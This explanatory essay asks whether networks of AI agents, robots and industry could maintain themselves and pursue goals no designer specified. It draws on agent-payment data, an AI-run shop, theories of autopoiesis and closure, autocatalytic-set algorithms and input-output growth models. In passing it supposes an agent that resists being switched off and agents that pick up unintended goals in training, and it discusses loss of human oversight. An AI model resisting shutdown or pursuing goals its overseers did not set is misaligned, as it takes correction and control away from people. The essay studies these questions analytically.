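# Could self-maintaining networks of AI systems acquire goals that no designer specified?

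## What would it mean for a network of AI systems to have goals nobody gave it?

An AI agent is an AI system that takes a series of actions to complete a task with little step-by-step instruction. *Virtual Agent Economies* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) describes a typical agent as a language model and an ordinary program that keeps the model running and on task. An agent planning a trip can search for trains, compare hotels and pay for both. Agents also deal with one another, which raises the question of whether a network of agents, machines and firms could keep itself running without people, and whether it would then pursue goals that no person chose.

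In MIT Sloan's *Who will own the AI agent economy?*, Ramesh Raskar of the MIT Media Lab predicts billions or trillions of AI agents, with one for every person, car, fridge and city. He does not claim to know whether that will take two years or ten.

### What agents do for one another today

The simplest dealings are purchases. A developer puts digital currency in an agent's wallet, and the agent spends it without asking a person to approve each payment. It might buy fresh data, a security check on some code, or an answer from a more capable model. The most widely used system for such purchases is x402. On Base, one of the blockchains it runs on, the system had handled only about 1,500 payments by the middle of 2025, but the total had passed 138 million by the third quarter of 2026, as Grigera Naón reported in *AI agents are on a shopping spree* (2026). More than 87% of the payments were for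 less than ten cents.

That total is poor evidence of a thriving economy. *How Agentic Is Agentic Commerce?* (Ling, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) traced 136.7 million of these payments on Base, worth about $44 million. About 21% went from a wallet to itself or circulated inside a closed group of wallets, and another 64% stayed within a linked group. Between $188,000 and $20 million reached an independent party, and the records do not allow a narrower range. Faking payments also costs almost nothing, because an intermediary covers the transaction fee.

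Even a genuine payment may not come from an agent, since an ordinary script leaves the same record. Hodge (2026), in *Who's Actually Paying?*, excluded suspicious flows on three blockchains and estimated that agents accounted for between 0.6% and 7.5% of the remaining value. The true share may be higher, because Hodge's test counts an agent that keeps buying one thing at one price as a script. Agents do buy things on their own, mostly for tiny sums, but nobody knows how much they buy.

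Companies are preparing for more transactions between agents. In June 2026 Mastercard launched a service that lets agents complete transactions among themselves, according to PYMNTS's *Mastercard Enables AI Agents to Pay Each Other* (2026). Later that month the cryptocurrency exchange OKX announced a marketplace where agents can hire each other, according to PYMNTS's *OKX Launches Marketplace for AI Agents to Do Business* (2026). Launching a service doesn't show that agents are using it. Visa, which has its own stake in the business, points out that there is no settled way to undo a payment that went wrong once money moves through chains of agents paying other agents.

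A few agents also run parts of firms. The startup Andon Labs signed a three-year lease on a shop in San Francisco, gave an agent called Luna $100,000 and a corporate card, and told it to open a store and make a profit. Luna chose the stock, set the prices and hired the staff. In August 2026 it recommended its first dismissal, which people at the lab reviewed and carried out (Stan, *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker*, 2026). The shop had not yet made a profit. Andon Labs also set up a café, where the lead agent advertised for a barista, interviewed candidates by phone and made offers (Fortune, 2026). People still do the physical work in both places.

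### Which networks the question concerns

Tomašev and colleagues use the term "sandbox economy" for a set of linked digital markets in which AI agents transact with one another. They classify these economies by origin and permeability. Somebody builds an intentional economy for a purpose, such as a safe experiment, whereas an emergent one arises because many people adopt agents for their own reasons. Permeability is the extent to which events in either the agent economy or the human economy affect the other.

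*Economy of Minds* (2026) describes a clearly intentional network. Its agents bid in auctions for the right to act, pay each other, and gain or lose wealth according to a reward for results. The wealth seems only to coordinate the agents' work, which would make the network nearly impermeable too. An agent that spends its owner's dollars on somebody else's data belongs to the opposite kind of network, one that is permeable and that nobody planned.

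Unspecified goals are mainly a worry in the opposite corner, where the agent economy is emergent and permeable. Tomašev and colleagues think present trends lead there by default. They also concede that a fully emergent and fully permeable agent economy is, in practice, just AI agents taking part in the ordinary economy. If the network has no boundary, anyone who asks whether it maintains itself must first say what belongs to it, whether that is only the agents or also the data centres, the power stations and the firms that own them. No single company or government can set that boundary alone, because permeability results from everyone's choices together.

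The word "emergent" can mislead because it describes how a network arose, not where its goals come from. Every agent in an unplanned network might faithfully do what its owner asks. A network might also pursue a goal its builders never intended, even if they planned it carefully.

A network could also change position over time. Tomašev and colleagues say that a fully sealed agent economy would be useless, meaning useless to people. But a network that had come to supply all its own needs could carry on without being useful to people. It could stop trading with them and still use the same land and electricity.

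### The car factory and the cell

Supplying all its own needs is much harder for a network than doing business. A car factory makes cars, and when one of its presses wears out, somebody orders a replacement from another factory. A living cell mostly makes itself. Its proteins help to build the membrane, the membrane holds the proteins together, and the machinery that makes new proteins is partly protein. The biologists Humberto Maturana and Francisco Varela coined the word autopoiesis, or self-production, for this kind of organisation in the early 1970s. *The Minary Primitive of Computational Autopoiesis* (Connor and Defant, 2026) uses the car factory to illustrate the opposite of autopoiesis, and groups nearly all present-day computing, including neural networks, with the factory. An outside objective shapes a neural network, and the network produces something other than itself.

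But industry as a whole is perhaps a better comparison to a cell than a single factory is. Together, steelworks, toolmakers, chip plants and power stations do make their own parts, but with people at almost every step to repair the machines, place the orders and decide what is worth making. Whether a network of AI systems could maintain itself depends on whether agents and robots could do those jobs.

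### Self-maintenance, goals and oversight

A network can maintain itself, have a goal, or be beyond human oversight, and any one of these can be true without the other two. Oversight here means people's ability to see what a system does, understand it, and stop or redirect it. If a self-maintaining network acquired a goal that no designer specified, that alone would not mean that it had a will of its own or that people had lost control of it.

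The yeast in a brewer's vat maintains itself. It turns sugar into new cells and replaces the ones that die. Few people would say that it has a goal in anything like the sense in which the brewer has one, and the brewer can end the whole business with heat. (Some philosophers would grant yeast a goal of a minimal kind, on the ground that some conditions are good or bad for its survival. They may be right, but they need an argument for it.)

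Luna was ordered to make a profit, and that goal guides what it stocks and what it charges. But Andon Labs holds the lease, employs the staff and put up the money, and without a profit the shop depends on the lab to stay open. Luna also remains under oversight, which has extended to the review of a single dismissal.

The nearest case of a loss of oversight alone is the "flash crash" of 2010, when US share prices collapsed and largely recovered within an hour. The usual explanation, which Tomašev and colleagues repeat as a warning, is that automated trading programs reacted to one another faster than any person could follow. Nobody supposes that the programs were trying to cause a crash, and they relied on their firms for everything from electricity to bug fixes. The loss of oversight was short and partial, since people could still close the exchanges, but it lasted long enough to do damage.

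People can easily mistake evidence for one of these claims for evidence for another. Even if all of those 138 million payments were genuine, they would show only that agents trade, not that agents could replace a burnt-out chip. An agent that resisted being switched off would be alarming for oversight and might reveal something about its goals, but it would still be running on hardware that people maintain. A network could also cause harm without all of the claims being true. An invasive weed, for example, has no plan, but it maintains itself, survives most attempts to control it, and does harm.

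### Three readings of "a goal no designer specified"

Agents constantly set themselves small goals that nobody asked for. Andon Labs told Luna to make a profit, and Luna wrote an attendance policy for its staff. Punctuality was in a sense a goal that no designer specified, but it was only a means to the profit that Andon Labs did specify. Luna also held to it only weakly. Stan reported that Luna lost track of the policy while one worker came late to 17 of 23 shifts, and that the lab had to prompt it to search its memory for its own rules. A subgoal like this becomes interesting only if it would outlast the goal it serves.

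With subgoals out of the way, the phrase still has at least three readings.

**One agent may have picked up the goal in training.** Training adjusts a model until its behaviour scores well. The designer chooses the scoring, but more than one goal can earn the same score, so the agent may end up with a goal the designer did not intend. Tomašev and colleagues cite work in which agents spontaneously learned to favour members of their own group. Such a goal belongs to the agent, which would keep it in any other network. The network widens the goal's effects, especially when thousands of agents run on copies of the same model.

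A network of AI systems might have an aim that none of its members has. Suppose every firm's purchasing agent has orders to secure computing power cheaply, and every supplier's agent has orders to sell more of it. If a government closes one data centre, the orders move elsewhere. If electricity gets more expensive, the agents find a cheaper region. The total amount of computing power keeps growing, although no agent aims to fill the world with computers. A sceptic will say that calling this an aim is a figure of speech, like saying that the market "wants" lower wages. The best reply is to disturb the system and see whether it keeps returning to the same outcome by varied means. If it does, it has what can be called goal-like persistence, which an observer can measure, though whether it deserves the word "goal" is a further question.

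*Economy of Minds* shows that agents can pursue a goal together without any of them holding the overall plan. Each agent has only a condition for waking up and an action to perform, yet the population organises itself into effective workflows as competent agents persist and weaker ones drop out. But the designers chose the reward that makes agents rich or poor, so they specified what the population ends up pursuing and left only its organisation open.

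**In one sense, a system's goal is a norm set by what it needs to continue.** A torn membrane is bad for a cell whatever anyone thinks, because the processes that make up the cell stop without a membrane. If a network maintained itself, a shortage of electricity or spare chips would be bad for it in the same way, by a standard that no person set. Such a norm is more like health than like a plan, and no agent in the network would need to be aware of it.

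The nearest experiment is *AI Agent Economics* (2026), which placed AI systems in environments where resources were scarce and agents needed energy to keep operating. Without any economic instructions, the agents produced things, exchanged resources, gave each other temporary support and negotiated over opportunities. The result is suggestive, but the experimenters wrote the rule that agents need energy, so they designed the need even if they didn't design the trading. A real network would need electricity regardless of what rules anyone wrote.

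The answer to the title question may well differ between these readings. An agent with an aim it picked up in training could exist today, inside a network that would fail quickly without human upkeep, and its developer could try to train the aim out. Retraining one agent would not remove an aim of the whole network, because no single agent holds it. People would have to change the rules or incentives under which the agents interact. Such an aim requires many interacting agents but no self-maintenance, and some would say that stock markets and bureaucracies already have one. The norm of continuing to exist is more demanding, because a network that breaks down fails by its own standards, rather than those of the people who maintain it, only if it produces and maintains itself. Much therefore depends on what counts as doing so.

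## When does a network count as producing and maintaining itself?

Since the early 1970s, theoretical biologists have tried to define what distinguishes a living cell from a whirlpool, which also keeps its shape while matter flows through it. Several proposed definitions of self-production, and later authors usually started from a gap they had found in an earlier one. The definitions concern how a system's parts produce one another, whatever the parts are made of, so they can be tested on mines and chip plants. Whether anything other than a living thing can satisfy them is disputed.

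### From self-production to equipment

Maturana and Varela's definition of autopoiesis, which *Autopoiesis and Critical Social Systems Theory* (2010) quotes from their 1980 book, sets two conditions for a network of processes that produce components. First, the components must interact in ways that "continuously regenerate and realize the network of processes" that produced them. Second, they must make the network "a concrete unity" in space, and so determine where it begins and ends. A cell's enzymes meet the first condition when they help build more of the cell's parts. Its membrane, which the cell also builds, meets the second.

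The first clause seems to cover too many things, including the water cycle. Rain feeds rivers, rivers fill lakes, lake water evaporates into clouds, and clouds produce rain, so every part helps to produce the others. In *Biological organisation as closure of constraints*, Montévil and Mossio (2015) trace the problem to a gap in Maturana and Varela's theory of autopoiesis. Living things are open to matter and energy but closed in their organisation, and the theory never specifies which parts form the closed circle or how that circle relates to the flow of matter and energy. The second clause could exclude the water cycle, which has no membrane, but the idea of self-production would remain just as vague.

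The theoretical biologist Robert Rosen distinguished the material that goes into a process from whatever transforms it. He wrote a process as f : A → B, where f turns input A into output B. In a reaction inside a cell, A is the raw molecules, B the finished ones and f the enzyme. Rosen borrowed Aristotle's terms and called A the material cause of B, and f its efficient cause. In *Life Itself* (1991) he argued that a material system is an organism if and only if it is "closed to efficient causation", meaning that the system itself makes every efficient cause at work in it. The material can come from anywhere, so a car factory can buy its steel, but it fails Rosen's condition because it also buys its presses.

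Rosen's condition is clear in theory but hard to apply. To test a real factory, one has to decide whether the electricity that drives a press is a material or an efficient cause, and likewise for the oil in its bearings. Montévil and Mossio raise the same problem for cells, objecting that Rosen did not specify what kind of thing corresponds to f.

The biologist Stuart Kauffman used Peter Atkins's definition of work as a constrained release of energy. When petrol burns in an engine, the cylinder and piston constrain the release so that it pushes the piston, whereas in a puddle it would produce little but heat. Somebody has to build the engine's constraints, but a living system, Kauffman argued, uses some of its work to build and repair the constraints that made the work possible. This loop is called the work-constraint cycle. Mossio and Bich (2014), in *What makes biological organisation teleological?*,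 accept it but find it incomplete, because Kauffman did not set out how the various constraints must depend on one another.

### Constraint, dependence and closure

Montévil and Mossio join the two ideas. They treat Rosen's efficient causes as constraints, much as Kauffman used the word, and they define closure as a relation among constraints. Their definition of a constraint starts from a process A → B, in which A becomes B, and a time scale τ (the Greek letter tau), which is the pace at which the process happens. An object C is a constraint on the process at τ if it meets two conditions:

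1. At τ, the process turns out differently, as far as B is concerned, when C acts on it than when C does not.
2. At τ, the features of C that make this difference come through the process unchanged.

Blood vessels meet both conditions. They bring oxygen close to every cell, whereas without them it would spread by diffusion. They also keep their shape while blood circulates, although they change over longer periods. An enzyme changes briefly when it binds a molecule, returns to its original form after releasing it, and eventually decays. It is therefore a constraint only on time scales longer than one binding event and shorter than its own lifetime.

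Under this definition, the press is a constraint on the shaping of one car door, because the job leaves it almost unchanged. The electricity is an input, because the job uses it up. The oil is a constraint over an hour and an input over a year. Whether something is a constraint therefore depends on the process and the period, so anyone who claims that a network maintains itself has to say for how long. A data centre may run for a week without new chips, but it will need many over ten years.

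Constraints wear out, so they can depend on other constraints that help make or repair them. Suppose C₁ acts as a constraint at time scale τ₁, and C₂ acts as a constraint, at time scale τ₂, on a process that makes or repairs the features C₁ needs for its job. Then C₁ depends on C₂, and C₂ is generative for C₁. For example, ribosomes, the cell's protein-building machinery, assemble an enzyme by following a strand of messenger RNA. The assembly doesn't use up the ribosomes or the strand, so both are constraints that the enzyme depends on. Montévil and Mossio call a dependence direct if C₂ controls the last step in making or maintaining some relevant feature of C₁.

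A set of constraints is closed if each constraint depends directly on at least one other in the set, and at least one other in the set depends on it, directly or indirectly. Strict closure also requires that the set cannot be divided into two sets that are each closed. Without this requirement, two unconnected bacteria would count as one system.

Montévil and Mossio illustrate this with five constraints. C₂ helps to make C₄, C₄ helps to make C₃, and C₃ helps to make C₂, so these three form a closed set. C₁ depends on another constraint but maintains none. C₅ is generative, but nothing in the example maintains C₅. Both therefore lie outside. The time scales in such a ring can't keep getting longer, because the ring comes back to its starting point. A closed set always includes some constraints that act faster than whatever maintains them and some that act more slowly. (A chip switches in less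 than a billionth of a second, and a plant needs weeks to make one.)

Closure also offers a way to draw a boundary around an open network of AI agents, which otherwise seems to lack one. The system consists of the constraints in the largest closed set, and everything else is its environment. The heart and lungs maintain each other, but on this view they are not a closed system by themselves, because they belong to a larger one, the body. By the same rule, if people and machines maintain each other, the people are part of the system.

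Montévil and Mossio might resist that last step. They consider a group in which some people hunt and others cook. Everyone needs both, but the cooking comes between the hunt and the meal. Montévil and Mossio therefore suppose that the dependence on the hunters is only indirect, and that the group is not one strictly closed system. They admit that they offer no theoretical justification for requiring direct dependence. The requirement matters a lot for an economy, where most suppliers are many steps away from the finished machine.

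*Biological Organization* (Bich 2024) reports a more basic objection from Cusimano and Sterner, who question whether there is a single right way to pick out the constraints in a system. They think that whether a system counts as closed would depend on what one is trying to explain. This is less of a problem for a factory than for a frog, because a factory has a parts list, but someone still has to choose the time scale.

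Rubin, Roli and colleagues (2026) list eight rival notions of closure in *Genealogies of organizational closure*, and say that people often confuse closure with feedback loops, recursive algorithms and biochemical cycles. This confusion is easy to make with software. A thermostat uses feedback to hold a room at a steady temperature, but it does not produce itself. An AI agent that restarts its own crashed copies does more to maintain itself than a thermostat does, but it does not replace the processors it runs on when they wear out.

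### Why the water cycle is only a cycle

Mossio and Bich use the distinction between processes and constraints to explain what the water cycle lacks. Cloud, rain, river and lake are successive stages of the same water. The shape of the ground channels that water, but the cycle does not make the ground. They concede that rivers carve their beds, but the water cycle would continue even if rivers carved nothing, because the conditions it needs exist whatever it does.

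Enzymes in a cell do not turn into one another in this way. Each one controls a process that helps to make or maintain others, and if the cell stopped making enzymes, the processes that they control would all but stop. Mossio and Bich therefore reserve the word closure for a loop among constraints and call a loop of transformations a cycle. (They also hold that only closure gives a system a goal, which is a separate argument. The philosopher Georg Toepfer disagrees, and would count the water cycle as goal-directed too.)

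Economies are full of cycles that are easy to mistake for closure. Aluminium goes from can to scrap to ingot and back to can, but the cans don't help maintain the recycling plant. Similarly, AI agents could pass the same dollars around a closed group of wallets for years, with each payment making the next one possible. The constraints in this case are the servers that process the payments. The loop is evidence of closure only if the agents' activity also maintains those servers, through a traceable chain of effects.

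A closed network still needs matter and energy from outside. A cell's parts decay and repairing them takes energy, so a cell that took in nothing would die. The cell is closed only in the sense that its constraints maintain one another while matter and energy flow through it. A closed industrial network would likewise dig up ore, take in sunlight and give off waste heat, and needing sunlight would make it no less closed than a plant.

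Under Montévil and Mossio's definition, however, each member of a closed set must depend on another member but may also depend on constraints outside the set. Suppose robots service the tools that make chips, the chips control the plant that makes the robots, and every service also requires a human technician. The robots, tools and chips form a closed set, but they would all eventually stop working if the technician left. Rosen's condition is stricter because it requires the system to make every efficient cause. The stricter condition is the relevant one for deciding whether a network could do without people, at least for whatever people contribute.

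### Striking out what the network cannot supply

Research on the origin of life has produced a way to calculate whether a network produces and maintains itself. Kauffman proposed in 1971 that life may have grown out of an autocatalytic set, a collection of chemical reactions that makes its own catalysts (substances that speed up a reaction without being used up). Mike Steel and Wim Hordijk later made the idea exact. *A Concise and Formal Definition of RAF Sets and the RAF Algorithm* (Hordijk, 2023) describes a network by its kinds of molecule, its reactions, which molecules can catalyse which reactions, and a "food set" of molecules that the surroundings supply.

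Write F for the food set and R′ for the reactions under test. The closure of F, in a sense of the word peculiar to this theory, is everything one can make by starting from F and running the reactions in R′ over and over, whether or not a catalyst is present. R′ sustains itself if, for each of its reactions, all the ingredients and at least one catalyst lie in the closure of F. The algorithm finds the largest such set by elimination:

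1. Start with all the reactions.
2. Work out what they can make from the food set.
3. Strike out every reaction that lacks an ingredient, or lacks any catalyst, among those products and the food.
4. Repeat with the reactions that remain, until a pass removes nothing.

Whatever is left sustains itself, and if nothing is left, the network contains no self-sustaining set. *Tractable Models of Self-Sustaining Autocatalytic Networks* (Steel and Hordijk, 2018) mentions uses of the theory in chemistry, ecology and the study of cognition. The theory can be applied to industry by treating each industrial process as a "reaction" and the equipment that makes it possible as a "catalyst". The following invented network has six processes, and its food set is ore in the ground, sand and sunlight.

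| Process | What it uses up | What it makes | Equipment it needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mine | ore in the ground, electricity | mined ore | robots |
| Smelter | mined ore, electricity | metal | robots |
| Power station | sunlight | electricity | chips |
| Chip plant | sand, metal, electricity | chips | serviced tools |
| Robot plant | metal, chips, electricity | robots | chips |
| Repair service | metal, electricity | serviced tools | a technician |

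The robot plant uses up chips when it builds them into robots, and it also needs chips in the computers that control it.

Suppose first that a human technician is available. None of the six processes makes technicians, so the technician goes into the food set with the sand and the sunlight. The network can make electricity from sunlight, use it to mine ore from the ground, and then make metal, chips, robots and serviced tools. Every process has the inputs and equipment it needs, so the first pass removes nothing and all six survive.

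If the technician is removed, the repair service drops off the list on the first pass, because nothing else can do the technician's job. The chip plant drops off on the second pass, because it has no serviced tools. Without new chips, the power station has no controls, and the robot plant lacks both its controls and one of its inputs. The mine and the smelter have no robots. All four drop off on the third pass, leaving the list empty. Removing the technician has closed all six industries, although only the repair service employed one.

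In practice the collapse would take time. The existing tools would keep working until they wore out, then the existing chips would wear out, and then the robots. The order of the passes shows what depends on what, but not how long each stage would last.

If robots can do the servicing, they count as equipment for the repair service, and all six processes can keep running on ore, sand and sunlight alone. The network then also has closure in Montévil and Mossio's sense, because robots service the tools, the tools make the chips, and the chips control the plant that makes the robots. All six processes are necessary, since removing any one stops the other five.

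The network with a technician and the network with repair robots both pass the test, though only the second could outlast people. The result depends on what the analyst puts in the food set. Sunlight clearly belongs there, but a technician belongs only if the question is whether the network can run with human help. An analyst who includes "skilled labour" or "spare parts" without considering this has already assumed an answer to whether the network maintains itself.

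Factories differ from chemistry in ways that affect the test. Hordijk's rule requires only one catalyst for each reaction, whereas a chip plant needs many machines at once. *Self-generating autocatalytic networks* (Huson, Xavier and Steel, 2024) extends the theory to reactions that require several catalysts at once. Some processes also obstruct others, as when a mine pollutes the water that a chip plant needs. *Algorithms for detecting and analysing autocatalytic sets* (Hordijk, Smith and Steel, 2015) handles such blocking when only a few substances cause it. The general problem is NP-hard, which means nobody knows an efficient method for solving it. The basic procedure is fast enough for large networks, but filling in the table would be difficult because no one has a complete list of what a modern chip plant needs.

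### Carrying on and getting started

Chemical and industrial networks also differ in how they can start. In the invented network, the robot plant needs chips, the chip plant needs serviced tools, and robots do the servicing, so each process needs another to have started first. Hordijk allows for this in chemistry because a reaction can happen slowly without its catalyst, so a self-sustaining set may only have to wait for a chance first reaction. A chip plant can't get started that way without tools. For cases where a chance start is impossible, Hordijk describes a stricter kind of set, whose reactions can occur in an order such that the ingredients and a catalyst for each one are already present. The six industrial processes fail that stricter test even with a technician.

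The problem gets worse if the power station in the table burns coal instead of using sunlight, and the mine digs that coal. The mine needs electricity and the power station needs coal, so neither can start from raw materials alone. The algorithm therefore removes all six processes at once, even though every input comes from inside the network or from the ground. Hordijk, Smith and Steel call a set like this a pseudo-RAF ("RAF" is their abbreviation for a self-sustaining autocatalytic set). They consider it of little direct interest for the origin of life, where nobody was there to supply the input needed to start it.

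For AI systems, the relevant case may be a network that needs outside help to start, because people have already built the mines, power stations and chip plants. In *The hierarchical organization of autocatalytic reaction networks*, Peng, Linderoth and Baum (2022) study chemical systems that can maintain themselves on a flow of food but need a temporary outside "seed" to start them. A self-maintaining network of machines would almost certainly need a seed too, and human industry would be that seed. Being started by people would not affect whether the network could continue without them.

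A network can start a loop without being able to sustain it. The simulations in *On RAF Sets and Autocatalytic Cycles in Random Reaction Networks* (2015) produced a wide range of networks that contained autocatalytic structures but could not sustain themselves. Similarly, a factory where robots build robots from parts delivered by lorry contains a loop, but production stops if the deliveries stop.

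### Does the network make enough?

The strike-out procedure doesn't account for amounts. According to *Autocatalytic sets in polymer networks with variable catalysis distributions* (2016), a self-sustaining set can in principle grow exponentially once it starts. But a network of machines might also pass the test while its robots wear out faster than it can build them.

A simple example has only two goods, robots and steel. Suppose a robot takes 2 tonnes of steel to build, and making a tonne of steel wears out r robots. (The figures are invented, and a real robot needs much else.) If r is 0.1, one robot makes 10 tonnes of steel before it wears out, enough for five new robots. If r is 0.6, it makes only 1.67 tonnes, enough for 0.83 of a robot. In general, each robot provides enough steel to build 1/(2r) new ones. The robot population can grow if r is below 0.5, can only replace itself if r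 is exactly 0.5, and must shrink if r is above 0.5. The decline can be slow. At r = 0.6, a thousand robots would still leave about 160 after ten rounds of replacement.

By the earlier definitions, a robot is a constraint on steelmaking over a minute's work, because the work leaves it unchanged. Over its whole life, steelmaking uses the robot up, and r measures how fast.

With thousands of goods nobody can follow the loops by hand. The economist Wassily Leontief wrote the problem as an equation between lists of numbers:

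x = Ax + d

x lists the total output of each good, and d lists what remains for users outside the system. A is a square table whose entry in row i and column j is the amount of good i needed to make one unit of good j, so Ax is what the industries use up in supplying one another. The equation rearranges to (I − A)x = d, where I is the identity matrix, which leaves any list unchanged. The system is viable if, whatever amounts the outside users want, some set of non-negative outputs will supply them.

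In 1949, David Hawkins and Herbert Simon published a necessary and sufficient condition for this, which is that every principal minor of I − A is positive. A principal minor is the determinant of the block formed by some or all of the rows and the matching columns. For steel and robots, the rows of A are (0, 2) and (r, 0), so the rows of I − A are (1, −2) and (−r, 1). The principal minors are 1, 1 and 1 − 2r, so the condition is again that r is below 0.5.

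*Spectral Methods in Complex Systems* (2025) relates the condition to the spectral radius of A, which must be below 1. The spectral radius is the size of the largest eigenvalue, and it determines whether the amounts required shrink or grow as one traces a good back to its inputs, then to the inputs of those inputs, and so on. Suppose an outside customer wants one robot and r is 0.1. The network has to build that robot, plus 0.2 of a robot to replace what wore out in making its steel, plus 0.04 to replace what wore out in making the steel for that, and so on. The total is 1.25 robots and 2.5 tonnes of steel. If r is 0.6, the terms are 1, 1.2, 1.44 and so on, and the total grows without limit. The equation still has a solution, but it is minus five robots and minus ten tonnes of steel, and negative production is impossible.

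Viability in this sense is slightly more than a self-maintaining network needs, because Hawkins and Simon required a surplus for outsiders. A network without customers could maintain itself at exactly r = 0.5, though it would have no reserve to cover losses from a flood or fire. John von Neumann's growth model covers that case more naturally. Each process has a list of inputs and a list of outputs, and firms choose the scale on which to run it. *Typical properties of optimal growth in the Von Neumann expanding model* defines the growth factor, here called g, as the largest number for which the output of every good is at least g times its input. If g is below 1, the system contracts, according to *Von Neumann's growth model* (2012). For steel and robots, g is the square root of 1/(2r), or about 2.24 when r is 0.1. Using robots to produce more robots takes two steps, one to make the steel and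 one to make the robots, so growth over both steps is 2.24 squared, which gives the factor of five.

These models simplify a great deal. Nikaido (2018), in *Hawkins–Simon Conditions*, lists the assumptions behind Leontief's system: each industry makes a single good, it uses its inputs in fixed proportions, and doubling the inputs doubles the output. Real firms substitute one material for another and get better with practice, which would help a network maintain itself. They also exhaust the best ores first, which would make that harder. So a growth factor of five might be a fair sign that a loop could last, but a factor of 1.02 would be very weak evidence.

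If the robots need an imported part, the network can build more of them only while its supply of that part lasts. Suppose each robot also needs one chip that the network cannot make, and the network has 1,000 chips. With r at 0.1 and one robot to begin with, it builds 5 robots in the first round, then 25, 125 and 625, using 780 chips. In the fifth round it has enough steel for 3,125 robots but chips for only 220. Those 220 make more steel and wear out, and the network cannot replace them. Starting with a million chips would allow only four more full rounds.

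The network would last much longer if it did not grow. If each robot built only its own replacement, a line starting with a single robot could last 1,000 robot lifetimes on the same stock of chips, which might be several thousand years if the chips did not degrade. An incomplete network can therefore long outlast its suppliers. It could also trade steel for chips, but then it would depend on the chipmaker.

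None of this shows up in the calculation if the analyst treats chips as something the network buys and leaves them out of table A. The condition is then still r < 0.5, and the network passes. This is the same mistake as putting the technician in the food set. In von Neumann's model, every good should be the output of at least one process. If nobody in the network makes chips, their output is zero, so the growth factor of the whole network falls to zero however productive the robots are.

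Even a network that passed both calculations could fail if its parts were not coordinated. Bich argues that closure of constraints is too narrow an account of living things because organisms also have to control when each part works. The bacterium *Synechococcus* gets energy from photosynthesis and also takes nitrogen from the air. Photosynthesis gives off oxygen, which is toxic to the enzyme that captures the nitrogen, so the bacterium photosynthesizes by day and captures nitrogen by night. The six industries would have a similar problem if the robot plant took all the metal in a month when the repair service needed some. Neither the strike-out procedure nor the growth factor covers timing, and in today's industry, keeping the machines running depends as much on the people who do the scheduling as on the people who do the repairs.

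## Can machines and markets meet that standard, or only living things?

The hypothetical network of mines, chip plants and repair robots passes the strike-out test in theory, because the test does not depend on what the parts are made of. Several biologists and philosophers doubt that a real network of machines could produce and maintain itself. Some of their reasons apply to a computer program but only weakly to a whole industry.

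### What a program lacks

In *Artificial Intelligence is Algorithmic Mimicry*, the biologist Jaeger (2023) argues that algorithms cannot be agents even in the sense that bacteria are. A cell's first goal is to keep making itself, and nobody gave it that goal. People supply an algorithm's instructions, data, computer and target. Training can make the target hard to see, but a language model still has one it didn't choose, such as completing text.

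His second argument is about hardware. Engineers keep software and hardware as separate as they can, so that one computer can run any program, but in a cell the two are inseparable. The genes hold the recipes for enzymes, enzymes read the genes, and an enzyme works only once it has folded into shape in a fluid whose chemistry the whole cell regulates. Jaeger argues that putting a program in a robot doesn't remove this difference, because people supply the robot's sensors and motors, whereas a cell makes its own equivalents. He accepts that a computer can simulate a self-producing system, but a simulated cell does nothing to repair the computer it runs on.

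Jaeger adds that an algorithm does no work to stay in existence, since anyone can store it, erase it and reload it without affecting how it runs. This argument is weaker than it looks, because a bacterial spore can also lie inert for years and then revive, and a stored file lasts only as long as somebody replaces the failing disks.

He thinks this would change if an algorithm generated its own hardware, to its own specifications and for its own goals. He sees three obstacles. Nobody knows what kind of computer would have goals of its own, computers would have to work without the split between hardware and software, and materials would have to become much easier to reconfigure.

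The first obstacle seems inconsistent with the rest of his argument. If organisms have goals because they make themselves, a machine that made itself should have them too, and wouldn't need them beforehand. The other two obstacles assume that a program must produce hardware the way a gene produces an enzyme. But the software in the six-industry network would run on ordinary rigid chips that the network itself had made. Jaeger could fairly reply that this is nothing like the intimate mixing in a cell, but Montévil and Mossio's definition of closure doesn't require such mixing.

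His third argument has held up least well. He holds that algorithms operate in a "small world" where every problem is already well defined, and so cannot cope with vague ones. Andon Labs told Luna to open a shop and make a profit, which left nearly everything undefined, and Luna opened one. But the lab chose profit as the goal, so his point about targets still holds.

### Unstable parts and complex chemistry

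In *Autopoiesis, Autonomy, and Organizational Biology*, Bich and Arnellos (2012) deny that a robot that repairs its own damage is self-producing. They were answering two writers who had interpreted autopoiesis through the work of the cybernetician Ross Ashby. Ashby's best-known machine, the homeostat, had fixed parts and stayed at rest until something disturbed it. A cell has no such resting state, because its parts are always breaking down or being used to make other parts, and only the pattern of production stays the same. The robot's damage comes from outside, and between accidents it could stand still and remain a robot.

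On this view, a self-producing system must make its own parts, and those parts must decay even without outside disturbance and help make further parts. Bich and Arnellos allow materials other than carbon, provided they behave as molecules do in these respects.

Whether that excludes industry depends partly on the time scale. Many proteins last hours or days, while chips and bearings last for years, but they wear out too. Bich and Arnellos quote Ezequiel Di Paolo, who calls circumstances precarious when a process would run down without the rest of its network. A power station that could get no spare parts would run down. A cell breaks old proteins into amino acids and builds new proteins from them, and a network that melted worn-out robots for steel would do something similar. An industrial network might therefore meet the requirement slowly. A program on a disk falls far short, because it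 neither makes new parts nor replaces its old ones.

Mossio and Bich argue from complexity instead. They know of no clear case of a closed chemical network outside living things, except in theory and in computer models such as Kauffman's autocatalytic sets. They think only complex chemistry could channel matter and energy well enough to keep such a network going. Flames and hurricanes can appear spontaneously because they are simple, but for the same reason they lack the many interdependent parts that closure requires. They think anything complex enough to have closure would be "at the edge" of biology.

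That last step makes their conclusion depend partly on how networks are classified. If any closed network would count as nearly biological, closure outside biology is unlikely by definition, but that would not stop anyone from building such a network. The claim about chemistry is more substantial, but Mossio and Bich support it by comparison with flames, hurricanes and simple reactions, and an industrial network is neither simple nor spontaneous.

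They call a system "non-biological" only if no organisms are among the constraints that make it up, and they are willing to grant closure to symbioses, ecosystems and perhaps even large climate systems. Today's economy has people among its constraints, so nothing in their argument prevents it from being closed already. Oddly, the economy would become non-biological, and so a system whose closure they doubt, if robots took over every job, even if each robot did exactly what a worker had done before.

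### A robot that replaces its own parts

The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel takes the other side. The neuroscientist Anil Seth and others had argued that AI systems cannot be conscious because they are not autopoietic. In reply, Schwitzgebel (2025), in *Minimal Autopoiesis in an AI System*, designed an imaginary robot from fairly ordinary parts:

1. The robot runs on solar power and moves towards light when its charge is low.
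2. Electromagnets hold its modules together, so it falls apart if the power runs out.
3. When it detects a fault, in a leg for example, it orders a new part. It scans the delivery, rejects anything incompatible, and swaps the good part for the bad one.
4. It has three processors, so it can eject a faulty one and run on the other two until a replacement arrives.
5. A plastic shell separates it from its surroundings. Sensors inside watch for light coming through cracks, and the robot replaces damaged pieces.
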